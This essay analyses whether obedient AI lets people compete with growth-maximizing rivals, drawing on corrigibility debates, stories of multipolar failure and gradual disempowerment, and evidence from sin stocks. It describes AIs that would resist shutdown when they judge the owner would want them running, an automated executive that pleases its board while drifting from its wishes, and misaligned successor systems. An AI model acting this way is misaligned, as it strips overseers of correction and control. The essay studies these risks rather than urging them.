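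But it is easier to bargain with a half-locust, such as a firm whose owners enjoy growth for its own sake and also hope to spend some of the money one day. These owners lose something when a race uses up resources, so they have a reason to agree to slow down. Full locusts are so alarming because no one can reach an agreement with them, but competition would have to produce such rivals over time, and a human-centered owner could negotiate while that was happening.

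A locust might not need much intelligence. One questioner imagined a superintelligence that starts a blight in every galaxy it reaches. Carlsmith accepted that crude things can be dangerous, since viruses kill people, but expected anything that fights intelligent opponents to need intelligence eventually. He also doubted that there is a single scale of competitiveness. A shark beats a gorilla in water and loses to it on land, and A may beat B, which beats C, which beats A. If values work like this, there may be no most competitive kind that ends up dominating, and neither locusts nor human-centered owners would be guaranteed to win.

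Someone also asked whether a civilization that had restrained competition at home might meet an alien civilization that hadn't, and lose. Carlsmith agreed that it would lose or get caught in an arms race, but he guesses that life is so rare that no aliens are within reach.

### What their world might contain

Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that a world of locusts would contain much of what people value, which would make it less of a loss. Locusts would have to build spaceships, so their world would contain knowledge and invention. Consciousness might come with any mind that models itself and its surroundings, in which case competition couldn't remove it without making the mind worse at its job. There might also be many kinds of creatures trying different strategies, which seems better than a universe full of identical paperclips.

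He is more doubtful about the rest. Cooperation is useful, but that gives nobody a reason to be kind to the weak. Some people hope that beauty is just good design, and he replies that missiles are not especially beautiful. In general, when two things are only correlated, as power and goodness sometimes are, pushing hard for one will usually break the correlation.

Bostrom considered the more specific hope that future agents would sing and dance for the same reason that animals and people put a lot of resources into display. A display that only the healthy or rich can manage, such as the peacock's tail, is hard to fake. He gave several reasons for doubt. Much display in nature exists to attract mates, and uploads could reproduce without them. Lenders already look at bank statements more than at Rolex watches, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would make display even less necessary.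 Some display is also not worth having, such as the potlatch ceremonies in the American Northwest, where rival chiefs competed by destroying large amounts of their own wealth.

Another of Carlsmith's questioners thought that competition would reward goodness, as markets do when they give people what they want. Carlsmith answered that markets respond to what people want in proportion to their money. Two unconscious machines could run a thriving trade in staples and paperclips. So this hope depends on human-centered owners keeping their wealth, which is the point in dispute. Carlsmith compares a locust world to nature as it is now, which some people love and others find horrifying. He thinks the chance that such a world would be terrible is serious enough that nobody should simply let it happen.

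### If defense is easier than attack

Locusts would do much less damage if they couldn't take what others already had. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk saw perhaps an 80% chance that defense is easier than attack in space, in most respects. On that view, doing nothing about locusts would lose about 20% of the value of the future in expectation. Carlsmith said in the talk that people often tell him they are confident that defense is easier, and that their confidence surprises him, though he doesn't claim any expertise in the physics.

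One reply on the LessWrong copy of the talk sketched the reasoning. Distances in space are so great that whoever reaches resources first needs only a small fraction of them for defense, unless an attacker sends far more. The reply also raised an important objection that the most efficient large structures may be too slow to dodge attacks, so a cautious owner would have to sacrifice substantial efficiency to build safer ones.

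The 80% is one person's rough judgment, and inferring a 20% loss from it is even less reliable. That inference assumes the future is a total loss if attack is easier and entirely safe if defense is. But strong defenses protect only what an owner already holds. Bostrom's second kind of defeat, in which the owner keeps everything she has but her share shrinks, could still happen if locusts reached most of the unclaimed galaxies first. Suppose that when defense is easier, locusts still get a third of what would otherwise have gone to human ends. The expected loss is then 20% plus a third of 80%, or about 47%.

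Strong defenses would also protect cruel societies. Another reader of the LessWrong copy imagined a distant settlement that turns to mass cruelty. If defense is easy, nobody can stop it, so even a universe safe from locusts might need good government before the first probes leave.

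## The case that owners will not order the copying

An obedient AI will copy a rival's plan only if its owner wants it to. Critics give two reasons why she may not, even when a good copy is available and she has the resources to use it. Owners make mistakes, and an obedient AI will follow their mistaken orders. Owners also act mostly through firms and governments, which may hand decisions to AI regardless of what the people in them want. Deception by a rival is a separate problem.

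### Obeying an owner who is wrong

Wei Dai raised the first objection in 2019, in the comments under Christiano's essay. An owner will make many mistakes that an ideal strategist pursuing her real goals would not. An AI that defers to her will go along with those mistakes, so it will do much worse than an AI that understood her goals and planned for them itself, especially if rivals are looking for mistakes to exploit. For instance, she may not understand a subtle plan and so never approve copying it.

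Alignment researchers call an AI corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Dai saw a basic tension between being corrigible and winning a long competition. He thought it was unjustified to treat successful strategy-stealing as the default until someone explained how one AI could do both.

Christiano proposes that owners instruct their AIs to acquire flexible influence, which leaves the choice of resources to the AI. Dai asked what happens if an owner doesn't realize that some resource is valuable. Christiano answered that she only has to accept the general argument. If she expects what her rivals are gathering to be more useful than what her own AI is, her AI would serve her better, by her own standards, if it did what theirs do.

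Dai didn't think a general argument was enough. Someone playing chess against a superhuman AI may know that it is taking better positions, but knowing this only helps her if she hands every move to her own AI that plays to win, and stops giving it her ideas about how to win. She would lose little by doing this in chess, because all she wants from the game is to win. An owner who hands over her whole fortune on the same terms has much more to lose if her AI has misunderstood what she wants.

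Christiano's answer to this depends on what "wants" means. He meant the preferences an owner would have on reflection, not the ones she would state today. He pointed out that she often can't tell whether she is in control, so an instruction to keep her in control has to refer to what she would count as control if she understood more. An instruction read this way allows plans she can't understand.

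Another participant, Issa, objected that people reflect in order to change their minds, so an AI that serves what its owner would want after reflection will often displease the owner now. Christiano expected the owner's present and reflective selves to agree about how much the AI should defer. He thought that if a well-calibrated AI understood the whole debate and still decided not to be corrigible, it would on average be right.

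Dai had earlier suspected Christiano of switching between narrow and broad senses of obedience. Now he was concerned that Christiano's idea of corrigibility seemed very different from the original one. The researchers who introduced the word "corrigible" wanted to make sure somebody could always press the off switch. But if an AI concludes, rightly or wrongly, that its owner would on reflection want it to keep running, it may resist when she reaches for the switch.

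Christiano replied that an AI serving its owner's reflective preferences is corrigible only if those preferences favor corrigibility, though he thought it might be wise to require corrigibility anyway, as a precaution. Dai replied that the AI would then have to learn several things besides corrigibility, such as how this owner would reflect and whose reflection to model. Christiano agreed that the AI must still be trying to do the right thing, and said the whole approach was most likely to fail because the AI was not trying to.

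"Every AI obeys its owner" can describe two different worlds. If obedience is narrow, owners keep control and bear the consequences of their mistakes. Broadly obedient AIs can compete, but their owners have to trust the AIs' judgment about what the owners would want. The defenders' two-stage plan requires broad obedience.

Dai offers himself as a small example of the problem because he failed to copy the publicly known strategy of investing in AI companies. People may pass up such investments because they doubt the forecast, never get round to investing, or dislike what the companies do. A capable AI could deal with the first two obstacles by giving a better forecast and placing the order. But if an owner objects to the companies themselves, a narrowly obedient AI will not buy the shares, and a broadly obedient one has to guess whether she would still object after reflection.

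Christiano worried that some people might make a more drastic mistake and hand their resources to an AI with goals of its own because it seemed like a good idea at the time. He thought this probably belonged on his list of failures, because it could happen even if researchers understood alignment perfectly.

### Boards that stop holding meetings

The second objection would apply even to owners who make no mistakes of this kind. The mathematician Andrew Critch gave an early version of it in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), which tells several stories about a "production web". The first runs as follows:

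1. Technology companies sell software that reads a firm's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers use it to automate most of their own jobs.
2. Firms that don't adopt it fall behind, so nearly all of them do.
3. Highly automated firms in materials, construction and utilities begin to trade mainly with each other. Together they can operate without anything from outside, and their last human workers leave with generous retirement packages.
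4. Human-run banks are too slow for these firms, which switch to digital currencies. Regulators lose the paper trail.
5. Goods become so cheap that nobody can prove harm in court. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or just keeping them quiet.
6. By the time people are sure that something is wrong, they depend on the firms and can't stop them. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually run out.

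Critch then varies the details and reaches the same ending each time. In one version, engineers automate their jobs before managers automate theirs. In another, banks automate instead of being bypassed, and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with loose rules boom and the strict ones have to relax theirs or lose importance. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach its result no matter who carries out which step. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. If one person wanders off, the others carry on and he catches up, and it matters little who is in front. In the production web, competition to produce keeps the process on course by eliminating people and anything else that is slow.

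Christiano and the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy both thought Critch's story was really about misaligned AI. Critch does write that the companies' true objectives are opaque networks of parameters left over from training the early software. Christiano asked where a firm that actually served its shareholders would go wrong, since it would automate and reinvest as fast as any other and then pay them the proceeds.

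The part of Critch's argument that matters most for obedient AI is in his reply, where the owners themselves order the AI to leave them out. At first the automated chief executive meets the board regularly to check that its decisions match the board's wishes. The board finds that these meetings slow the company down, so it tells the executive to hold fewer. The executive warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less well, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop, but the boards fail to reach an agreement.

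Christiano thought an executive like this was a textbook case of misalignment, because it keeps the board content while drifting away from what the board wants. Another reader suggested that the dispute depended on how much work the meetings took. If a small team could do the checking in a couple of days, the system starts out only slightly misaligned and competition causes most of the damage. If the checking takes a large share of the effort needed to train the system, the failure looks much more like an ordinary failure of alignment.

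I think Christiano is right that Critch leaves out a step. A board can stop reviewing decisions and still keep the right to collect the profits and replace the executive, much as someone can own a pension fund without looking at individual trades. Critch has to explain how giving up review makes the board lose its other powers. The best explanation in his story is that a board that no longer understands the business can't tell when to use those powers, and that by then the law and the banks can no longer help.

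### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how that outside help might disappear. It argues that economies, states and cultures now serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. The systems also can't run without human work and thought, which creates an incentive to keep people alive and reasonably satisfied. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always applied.

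The paper's main example is the economy. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and about 60% of output has gone to labor for more than a century. Somebody in a rich country can reliably buy coffee because she has money, which she has mainly because she can do useful work. If AI does the work instead, wages disappear, and businesses produce what the people who still have income want. Strikes become ineffective, and an industry that decent people refuse to work for can use AI instead.

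Several pressures push firms to replace people with AI. A firm that insists on close human oversight makes slower and worse decisions than its competitors. Training a human expert takes years, while copying an AI takes only computing power. Employers of people must also deal with minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes, and few comparable requirements apply to AI. Once people expect a job to be automated, they stop training for it, which makes automation harder to avoid.

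People might try to use the state to protect themselves, but Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to spend their growing wealth on influencing it. A government funded by taxes on AI profits also has little reason to care what its citizens think. In the milder outcome, people stay rich by today's standards while their share of the economy shrinks toward zero. In the harsher one, AI outbids them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning each AI with its designers' intentions is not enough to prevent these outcomes.

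According to the strategy-stealing argument, owners can keep the share of resources they start with. But most people's most valuable resource is their own labor. If AI makes that labor nearly worthless, they won't have the money to copy a rich rival's investments, even with a perfectly obedient AI that knows which ones to make.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that power might end up with a fairly small number of capital owners, executives and officials once states no longer need their citizens' work. But it says the 2025 paper does little to show that those people would lose power too, unless their AIs are misaligned. Readers of the 2025 paper made the same point. One expected AI-run companies to pay most of their surplus to human shareholders, and asked for a concrete story in which AIs pursuing things no human endorses win, rather than dictators or shareholders. He also asked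 why no politician would win an election by promising to stop building gold statues of AI gods while everyone starves.

One of the paper's co-authors replied that owners already have little control over what they own. He had little idea what the companies he held stock in were doing, and he suspected that many chief executives don't understand most of what goes on in their companies. An executive who does notice a harmful practice can't end it by closing a department if every competitor follows the same practice. The reader answered that companies mostly act in their shareholders' interests despite this ignorance. I find that persuasive about dividends, but less so about the harmful practice, which an individual shareholder can't end by voting.

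### Why not ask the AI?

Greenblatt's main reply to the 2025 paper is that people would ask for advice. Someone with a wise and obedient AI can ask it what will happen if she runs her company or country in a proposed way. If it predicts that she will lose all power, she will do something else. She only has to want to keep her position, as shareholders, board members and officials all do. She doesn't need to be noble or reach an agreement with anybody. Greenblatt also thinks these people are too shrewd to put an AI in charge of an organization and order it to serve the organization's mission instead of them.

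One critic thought that even consulting the human owners would be too slow. When AIs can simulate a meeting in seconds, he argued, a company that gives its humans days or weeks to think will not survive. Greenblatt said this missed his point, which is about who finally spends the profits. He is happy for owners to let AIs make all the decisions, and thinks this would even be better if the AIs were truly loyal.

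The same critic gave a better example. An obedient AI might tell its owner that it can build a successor that will make her win but has only a 90% chance of being aligned. If she agrees, the AI has warned her honestly and done what she asked, but she still faces a 10% chance that the successor is misaligned. Her choice may even be sensible if she expects to be ruined otherwise.

How much control she stands to lose depends heavily on how often she receives such an offer. Greenblatt thinks that failing to align a successor would be roughly a one-time loss. A single gamble with a 90% chance of success reduces her expected control by a tenth. If each generation of AI brings a new, independent gamble at the same odds, her chance of still being in charge is about 48% after seven generations and 12% after twenty. Owners could therefore start with perfectly obedient AI and lose it through their own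 informed choices.

Jan Kulveit replied that Greenblatt overestimates how freely even powerful people act. In his view, a prime minister or chief executive gets status and money from an institution and in return does what keeps it strong, mostly without noticing the bargain. Kulveit imagined a polite AI confirming to someone that she is gradually losing power and telling her that the remedy is a massive reform of the government. The AI then says it can't help her destabilize the government, because that is illegal and government-aligned overseers are watching, and offers her mental health advice instead.

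Another co-author illustrated the point with a government that deploys a slightly superhuman AI. Some officials want it to care about world peace and others want it to put domestic interests first, so its instructions are muddled. Factions keep editing them, and the AI ends up promoting the growth of one power structure. Greenblatt agreed that infighting could be catastrophic if it gave an AI badly wrong goals. His argument covers AIs that serve particular people. It is much weaker for an AI that serves an office, because nobody there has the authority to ask on everyone's behalf.

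People also might not want the advice. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes half-seriously proposed a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", which says that an AI that satisfies foolish preferences doesn't create wisdom out of nothing. Someone may want to survive but also not want to think too hard about her beliefs. Her AI couldn't satisfy both wishes, so her coming to harm wouldn't prove that it had disobeyed her. Developers could build AIs that favor the wish to survive, but Byrnes noted that such AIs would steer their owners by design, which raises Dai's worry about broad obedience again.

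A reader used Christiano's own reasoning to argue that the damage would be limited, because people who ignore good advice lose influence and those who take it keep theirs. If only 1% of people listen, human influence over the future falls by a factor of 100, which is terrible but happens only once. Byrnes replied that some problems can be solved only if nearly everyone listens. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, US rules got in the way of testing. If half the officials had asked their AIs how to avoid banning tests and the other half had asked how to follow the letter of the law without embarrassment, the tests might well have stayed banned.

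Carl Shulman defended a version of the advice argument in 2021, in the discussion of Critch's stories. He pointed out that a few governments hold most of the world's power. The United States, its NATO allies and Japan together then produced over $40 trillion a year, and China over $14 trillion, in a world economy of about $130 trillion. He expected the leaders of these governments to stop unregulated competition if their AIs told them it would kill them and everyone else, just as leaders have so far avoided nuclear war. Critch still thought there was at least a 10% chance of a race to the bottom on AI control or safety between two or more cultures this century.

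Another participant worried that leaders might trust AI with military decisions it wasn't good at because it had done so well at everything else. Shulman answered that an AI capable enough to receive such power should also be able to forecast the disaster. That may not follow, since an AI could be excellent at logistics and poor at judging how a rival government will react. Forethought's *could ai help solve philosophy*, an interview with Dai, discusses the more general question of whether the philosophical and strategic competence of leading AIs must lag dangerously behind their skill at coding, math and science. Greenblatt's argument depends on that gap being small, because the advice he has in mind is strategic.

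The 2026 essay *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* questions whether a society whose judgment has already deteriorated could recognize the problem and coordinate a response. It argues that Kulveit and colleagues assume today's institutions still serve people well enough to correct their own errors, and that their proposed remedies may not work if this assumption is too generous. The essay also cites a 2026 paper by Subramanyam Sahoo that extends Kulveit and colleagues' argument to short-sighted policymaking. Deteriorating judgment counts against Greenblatt's argument only if it affects the powerful as well as the public, since he needs only some of the powerful to retain good judgment.

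Others think better AI design would be enough. A comment under *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai* claims that corrigibility, in a different sense from Christiano's, would solve exactly this kind of problem. But a corrigible AI only lets its owner correct it, which the owner may choose not to do. The board in Critch's story could have corrected its executive at any time, but chose to cancel the meetings.

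### Evidence that owners listen or don't

Both sides appeal to history. Critics cite climate change, where governments have done too little despite decades of detailed warnings, and the AI companies themselves, whose leaders acknowledge grave risks but continue because somebody else would. Shulman prefers to compare the situation to nuclear war. A leader who starts a nuclear war will probably die in it, while most of the harm from climate change falls on other people later. Greenblatt's claim is about selfish owners, so the most informative cases would be those in which an AI warns someone that she herself is about to lose control.

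Companies could start collecting such cases. Before a board gives an AI more authority, it could ask for a forecast, such as the chance that it will still be able to replace the system in two years, and record the forecast and its decision. On Greenblatt's view, boards will act on bad forecasts even if they lose market share as a result, while on the critics' view, they will act when they have little to lose but give the AI more authority anyway when a competitor is close behind. Boards could also run drills in which they actually replace the system or redirect its profits. If boards that have given up regular meetings can still do this easily, Critch's story is much less convincing.

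The successor gamble is easier to study, because researchers could present executives with it in a realistic business simulation. By varying the odds that the successor is aligned and the size of a rival's lead, they could measure how much risk executives accept and whether they keep accepting it over repeated rounds. Governments would need a separate test, in which the AI warns officials that citizens will lose influence but the officials will keep theirs.

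Any study of real companies would have to follow all of them from the start, including those that fail. If the cautious ones go bankrupt, a survey of the survivors will find that few owners listen to advice, even if many did.

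## How much human ends cost while resources are being gathered

Even if the owner tells her AI to accumulate resources, and it does this as well as any rival's AI, she still wants to live well and look after other people in the meantime. She may also refuse to make money in some ways. A growth maximizer has none of these costs. How far she falls behind depends partly on how large they are, but mostly on whether they grow as she gets richer.

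### Three kinds of tax

In Christiano's example, people hold 99% of all resources and a rival holds 1%. Suppose people invest only a tenth of what they have for the long run and use up the rest, while the rival invests everything. People then have 9.9 units to the rival's 1, so the rival's share rises from 1% to 9.2%. If both sides grow equally fast afterwards, it stays at 9.2%.

A fixed tax is a bill that comes every year but stays the same in dollars. The owner who starts with $100, earns 10% a year and spends $1 a year pays this kind, which is why she settles at 90% of her rival's wealth. In general, if an owner spends a fraction c of her starting wealth each year and her investments grow at rate r, the fraction of her final wealth that she loses is

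c / r

The same spending would cost her half of her final wealth if her investments grew at only 2%, and at 1% she would never get any richer. Most of this loss comes from slow growth in the early years. After a century of 10% growth, the owner who began with $100 has more than $1.2 million, and spending a dollar a year has almost no effect on her wealth from then on.

A proportional tax rises with her wealth, so it lowers her growth rate. If people grow one percentage point a year slower than the rival, their lead of 99 to 1 disappears after

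ln(99) / 0.01 ≈ 460 years

If they grow ten points slower, it disappears after about 46 years.

| What people with 99% give up | Rival's share after 100 years | Rival's share after 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Nine-tenths of their resources, once | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| 1% of starting wealth every year, with 10% growth | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| One percentage point of growth | 2.7% | 99.6% |
| Ten percentage points of growth | 99.6% | almost 100% |

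After a century, using up nine-tenths of everything still looks like a much worse mistake than losing a percentage point of growth. But after a thousand years, the people who used up nine-tenths have 91% of all resources, and the people who grew more slowly have less than 1%.

Counting in years can be misleading, though, because AI may make economies grow much faster. If an owner reinvests 99% of her returns and her rival reinvests all of his, how far she falls behind depends on how much his wealth multiplies before the competition ends, however long that takes. If his wealth multiplies by G, hers multiplies by G^0.99. If G is a trillion, she ends up with about 76% of what full reinvestment would have given her. If she reinvests only 90% of her returns, she ends up with about 6%.

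### Owners who care less about the future

The most obvious human end is living well now. Christiano treats this as a one-off cost. That seems odd at first, because someone who spends 1% of her wealth every year is in effect paying an annual tax, which shrinks her share of total wealth toward zero.

But the loss can be one-off for humanity as a whole even if it compounds for most individuals. Suppose patient owners, who reinvest everything, hold 9 of people's 99 units, and owners who grow one point slower hold the other 90. After 500 years, the 90 units have shrunk to about 0.6 relative to the rival's 1 unit. The rival then has 9.4% of the total, and its share can never rise above 10% because the patient owners grow as fast as it does.

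Christiano had described this process in *Why might the future be good?* (2013). Patient investors earn more and eventually own most of the wealth. People who care about the future may also have more children in order to influence it, or use their political power to shape government in 100 years instead of to win today. He concluded that natural selection favors patience, and that people who care today about what happens in a thousand years will have the most influence then.

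He was fairly happy with this, because he thought people's wishes for the distant future are closer to their moral views than to their selfish interests. He guessed that, judged by his own values, a mixture of humanity's long-term preferences would be perhaps 10 times worse than those values, and probably not 1,000 times worse. But he admitted that he was judging mainly from academics and intellectuals, who may be unusual even in what they want for the future.

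A reader objected that this argument assumes people will build systems with stable values before competition changes those values too much, and that such systems will be efficient enough to survive. Christiano put the chance of handling the transition above 50% but below 90%. Obedient AI makes the first assumption easier to accept, but keeping values stable might still slow growth.

Wei Dai objected that even a one-time loss might forfeit much of the universe's potential value. If people put a hundredth of their resources toward the long run instead of a tenth, the rival gets about half of everything. If they put in a thousandth, it gets 91%. So Dai may be right that the loss is ruinous even if Christiano is right that it happens only once. The size of the loss depends on how much of the world's wealth belongs to people as patient as the rival, which neither of them estimated.

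Dai also pointed out that the argument may fail if people's values are inconsistent over time. Someone might spend 5% of her wealth this year and intend to save everything from next year on. She sees this as a one-off expense, but if she makes the same decision every year, the losses compound. Her AI could hold her to the plan, but only if she agreed to that in advance and it ignored her when she changed her mind.

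Christiano suggested that a majority could take back the rival's advantage by taxing savers, which wouldn't require the majority to be patient. If the majority's wealth grew one percentage point a year slower than the rival's, a tax of about 1% a year on the rival's wealth could cancel the difference, as long as the majority could still enforce it. He expected people's short-term preferences to be mostly compatible with gathering and defending resources, but said he wasn't confident about this.

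### Taking good ends to other galaxies

Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that good ends put a competitor at almost no disadvantage, even in an extreme race. In his example, two neighboring civilizations begin settling an empty universe at about the same time, using self-replicating probes. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into places where people lead rich and happy lives, while the Locusts only want to spread.

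Shulman's Eudaimonians travel as fast as they can until they reach the farthest galaxies, and only then start building for happiness. Until then, their probes differ from the Locusts' only in carrying an extra instruction. A probe already needs enormous amounts of astronomical and technical data, so he supposes the instruction might add one part in a billion to its storage. Engines, fuel and shielding weigh far more than the data, so it might slow the probe by one part in a trillion. In the time the Locusts travel 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians travel 9,999,999,999.99. The instruction can be to wait for orders sent later, so it doesn't have to define a good life.

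The argument holds only if the race ends, because if unclaimed galaxies extended without limit in every direction, a civilization that expanded even slightly faster would eventually surround the slower one. Shulman relies on the expansion of the universe, which carries distant galaxies out of reach and leaves only those within a few billion light-years to settle. He also assumes that error-correcting codes keep the instruction from changing as the probes copy themselves, which is much easier with digital files than with genes.

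Suppose the two civilizations start ten light-years apart, so that on the Eudaimonians' side, the Locusts begin ten light-years behind. To overtake within 10 billion light-years, the Locusts must be faster by more than one part in a billion. Shulman's estimate of the Eudaimonians' speed penalty is a thousand times smaller than this, so his conclusion holds even if the estimate is several hundred times too low.

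Carlsmith imagined that a locust might gain a 1% speed advantage by burning a whole galaxy. A civilization that is always 1% faster would make up a ten-light-year lead after travelling about a thousand light-years, and would then arrive first almost everywhere. In this race, then, a civilization with good ends loses almost nothing if its speed penalty is below a very low threshold, and almost everything if it is above.

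Shulman answers that the Eudaimonians would burn resources too. Early in the race, resources burned for speed may win many more, so someone who wants happy lives has as much reason to burn them as a Locust has. As the universe fills up, extra speed wins less and less, so the Eudaimonians would stop, and they would never burn the last places they reach. Burning resources protects their share but reduces the total left to use. If both civilizations burn half of what they take, the Eudaimonians still get half of the galaxies, but with only half of the resources in each one.

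Some of the burning Shulman describes is also nearly useless. He mentions taking apart clusters of galaxies to build telescopes and transmitters that would speed up the frontier by one part in a trillion for a short time. That is well below the threshold, so the Eudaimonians could ignore it and lose almost nothing. Whether anything could give a lasting advantage of more than one part in a billion is mostly a question for physicists and engineers rather than moral philosophers.

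One commenter agreed with the argument but said that competing as hard as everyone else for so long, and then stopping at the right time, takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Someone replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human. Another commenter asked who would pay to include the instruction when the builders wouldn't personally benefit from it. Someone answered that the first launches would require a huge common effort, and that people would find it hard to get excited about probes that only make more probes.

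A commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought a race to launch might disadvantage people who want to reflect. In Shulman's example, each year of delay puts a civilization about one light-year behind, so waiting more than ten years would lose it the frontier. Probes that wait for orders let people put off deciding what they want from the galaxies, but they don't help anyone who is still deciding whether to launch.

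Shulman's argument covers the final stage of expansion, when probes can carry an owner's values as a short file. It is much less informative about the earlier stage, when owners live on Earth among people they care about and compete under laws and customs. An owner who falls steadily behind during that earlier stage may have very few probes to carry the file.

### Scruples about how to make money

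Refusing to lie or exploit people costs an owner something during the competition itself. Suppose she rules out one line of business. If a fraction w of her wealth would otherwise have gone into it, and it earns p percentage points a year more than her other investments, her growth rate falls by roughly

w × p

This is a proportional tax, so even a small one matters if it lasts long enough.

An owner can put off acting on some scruples until the expansion is over. In the discussion under Shulman's essay, a critic worried that the probes' control software might suffer during a long expansion. The reply was that probes consist mostly of engines, fuel and shielding, with little room for computation, and that people who care could make up for some suffering by creating much more happiness later with very few extra resources. That would satisfy an owner who objects to suffering because it makes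 the world worse overall. An owner who thinks it is wrong to make one being suffer for another's benefit has to give up the strategy now, because later happiness doesn't answer her objection.

Some measurements come from investors who refuse to own certain companies. Hong and Kacperczyk (2009), in *The price of sin*, studied American alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies. They expected pension funds, universities and other institutions that face public criticism to avoid these shares, making them cheaper and so more profitable for everyone else. Institutions held about 23% of the shares, compared with 28% for similar companies. Mutual funds, which are freer to buy what others avoid, did not hold less of them than of similar companies.

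From 1965 to 2006, the sin stocks beat comparable stocks by 0.26 percentage points a month, or about 3% a year, after adjusting for company size, valuation, recent price movements and exposure to the market. Without tobacco, the premium was still 2.5% a year. Hong and Kacperczyk attributed the premium partly to neglect by investors and partly to the risk of lawsuits, so some of it may be compensation for risk rather than for a lack of scruples.

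In *Sin Stocks Revisited*, Blitz and Fabozzi (2017) argued that sin doesn't explain the extra returns on sin stocks. They found similar extra returns in the United States and Europe, but no significant one in Japan. When they also adjusted for how profitable companies are and how cautiously they invest, the extra return disappeared. Swedroe's *Sin Stocks Are Profitable* reports a similar result by Richey, in which extra returns of 2.5% to 2.9% a year fall to 0.1% in a model that includes both traits.

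Sin stocks still earned more before the adjustment, so an investor who simply drops them can expect to earn less. But Blitz and Fabozzi point out that she can make up for this by buying more of other companies that are just as profitable and cautious. If they are right, this is a good small-scale example of strategy-stealing. She doesn't copy the investment in tobacco. She works out why it pays and finds the same advantage in a business she doesn't mind owning. (Blitz works for an asset manager, Robeco, which gives him more practical experience of this than most academics but also a commercial interest in the subject.)

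Han, Li and Onishchenko (2021) disagree in *Shunned Stocks and Market States*. They extended the American data to 2018 and found that sin stocks still earned an extra 43 basis points a month, or about 5% a year, after adjusting for seven factors. Many such patterns fade once researchers publish them, but this one grew after 2009. They think the growth of ethical investing drove more buyers away from these stocks.

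The studies' results may differ partly because they weight companies differently. Hong and Kacperczyk's main portfolio counted every company equally, whereas Blitz and Fabozzi weighted companies by market value and also included weapons makers. Weighting by value is more informative for owners who hold most of the world's wealth, because they could put only a tiny part of their money into a small brewery, however well it did.

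Even by the higher estimates, such owners give up little in returns. In Blitz and Fabozzi's global data, alcohol, tobacco, gambling and weapons companies made up 2.2% of the stock market on average. If these companies earn three percentage points a year more than the rest of the market, avoiding them costs 2.2% of that difference, or just under 0.07 points a year. At that rate, the rival in Christiano's example would need nearly 7,000 years to catch up with the owners of the other 99%.

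A real investor has found a similar cost. Norway's oil fund is not allowed to own companies that make certain products, including tobacco and some weapons. According to IPE, a magazine for pension investors, the fund's managers calculated that these exclusions had lowered the return on its stock index by 0.04 percentage points a year. CIO's *Tobacco, Weapons Exclusions Reduce Norway Fund's Returns* reports an earlier calculation, covering 12 years, that found a reduction of 0.10 points a year.

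A small rival, however, could put everything it has into the stocks that others avoid. If it started with 1% of all wealth and grew three points a year faster than everyone else, its share would double in about 23 years. By then it would own nearly the entire sector and would have to invest any further money where everyone else does, so the size of the sector limits it to a one-off gain of about one percentage point of all wealth. In practice, its own buying would push prices up and end the premium sooner.

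That limit depends on the forbidden sector staying small. If the cheapest way to run almost any business involved deceiving customers or using digital workers that suffer, w would be close to 100% and the owner would lose the full three points. The rival would then catch up in about 150 years. Boycotts may also become more expensive as more people join them. Funds with some kind of ethical screen managed about 12% of professionally invested American money in 2001, and nobody has observed the premium when 99% of investors stay away. But companies that 99% of investors refuse to finance might not grow very large.

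### Refusing to lie

Stock returns are a poor guide to how much owners lose by having scruples about their own behavior. Buying tobacco shares from another investor doesn't itself produce more cigarettes, but an owner who refuses to lie to a supplier may lose the deal.

The Norwegian fund's exclusions for bad conduct, such as human rights violations, severe environmental damage and gross corruption, come a little closer. CIO reports that these exclusions raised the fund's return by 0.04 percentage points a year over the same 12 years. But the fund can only act on misconduct that somebody has discovered, and discovery is often what makes misconduct expensive. A company that deceives people without being caught stays in the fund and adds to the fund's profits.

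How much a liar gains probably depends on how long people remember the lie. A good reputation is a form of flexible influence, so a liar may be giving up one kind of influence to get another. If suppliers keep good records and share them, an honest owner could get better terms, and honesty might even be a net advantage. If most deals are with strangers, or a rival can keep trading under new names, the liar gains each time and the honest owner falls further behind. Obedient AI could help either honest owners or liars, since it can quickly check a trading partner's history but can also invent a convincing false one.

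### Telling the kinds of tax apart

A fairly simple experiment could measure this. Researchers could have copies of the same AI model run simulated businesses for many years, reinvesting what they earn. They would tell half the copies to maximize profit and the other half to do so without deceiving anyone. They could then vary how well customers and suppliers remember past dealings and how many of the businesses are honest.

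The ratio of honest to dishonest wealth over time would be more informative than the final bank balances. On a logarithmic scale, a one-off tax makes this ratio drop and then level off, while a proportional tax makes it fall in a straight line. If a run ends too early, the two taxes could easily look alike, as they do in the table's figures for the first century.

The same test would work for spending. Researchers could follow owners who let AI manage their money and compare each of them with an identical fund that reinvests everything. An owner's wealth should settle at a stable fraction of the fund's if her spending stays roughly constant as she gets richer, but that fraction will keep shrinking if she keeps spending the same percentage of her wealth. The researchers would need to report the most patient owners separately, because those owners hold nearly all of the human share in the long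 run and an average over everyone would be a poor measure of how they do.

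## Rivals that accept risks to everyone

A rival can also pull ahead by taking risks that a cautious owner refuses. How much this harms the cautious owner depends on who suffers if the gamble fails. A private risk threatens only the fortune of the owner who takes it, while a shared risk, such as a war or an engineered disease escaping from a laboratory, threatens everyone. Obedient AI doesn't remove shared risks, because it will carry out dangerous orders as reliably as safe ones.

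### Gambles an owner can refuse

Suppose a group of gamblers each stake their whole fortune every year on ventures that pay very well nine times out of ten and otherwise bankrupt them. After 50 years, a cautious owner who ignored them has outlasted all but about one in 200. The few survivors may be so rich that, if the bets are good enough, the gamblers as a group still increase their share of total wealth. But in that case the cautious owner can copy them by spreading part of her wealth over many ventures that don't all fail together.

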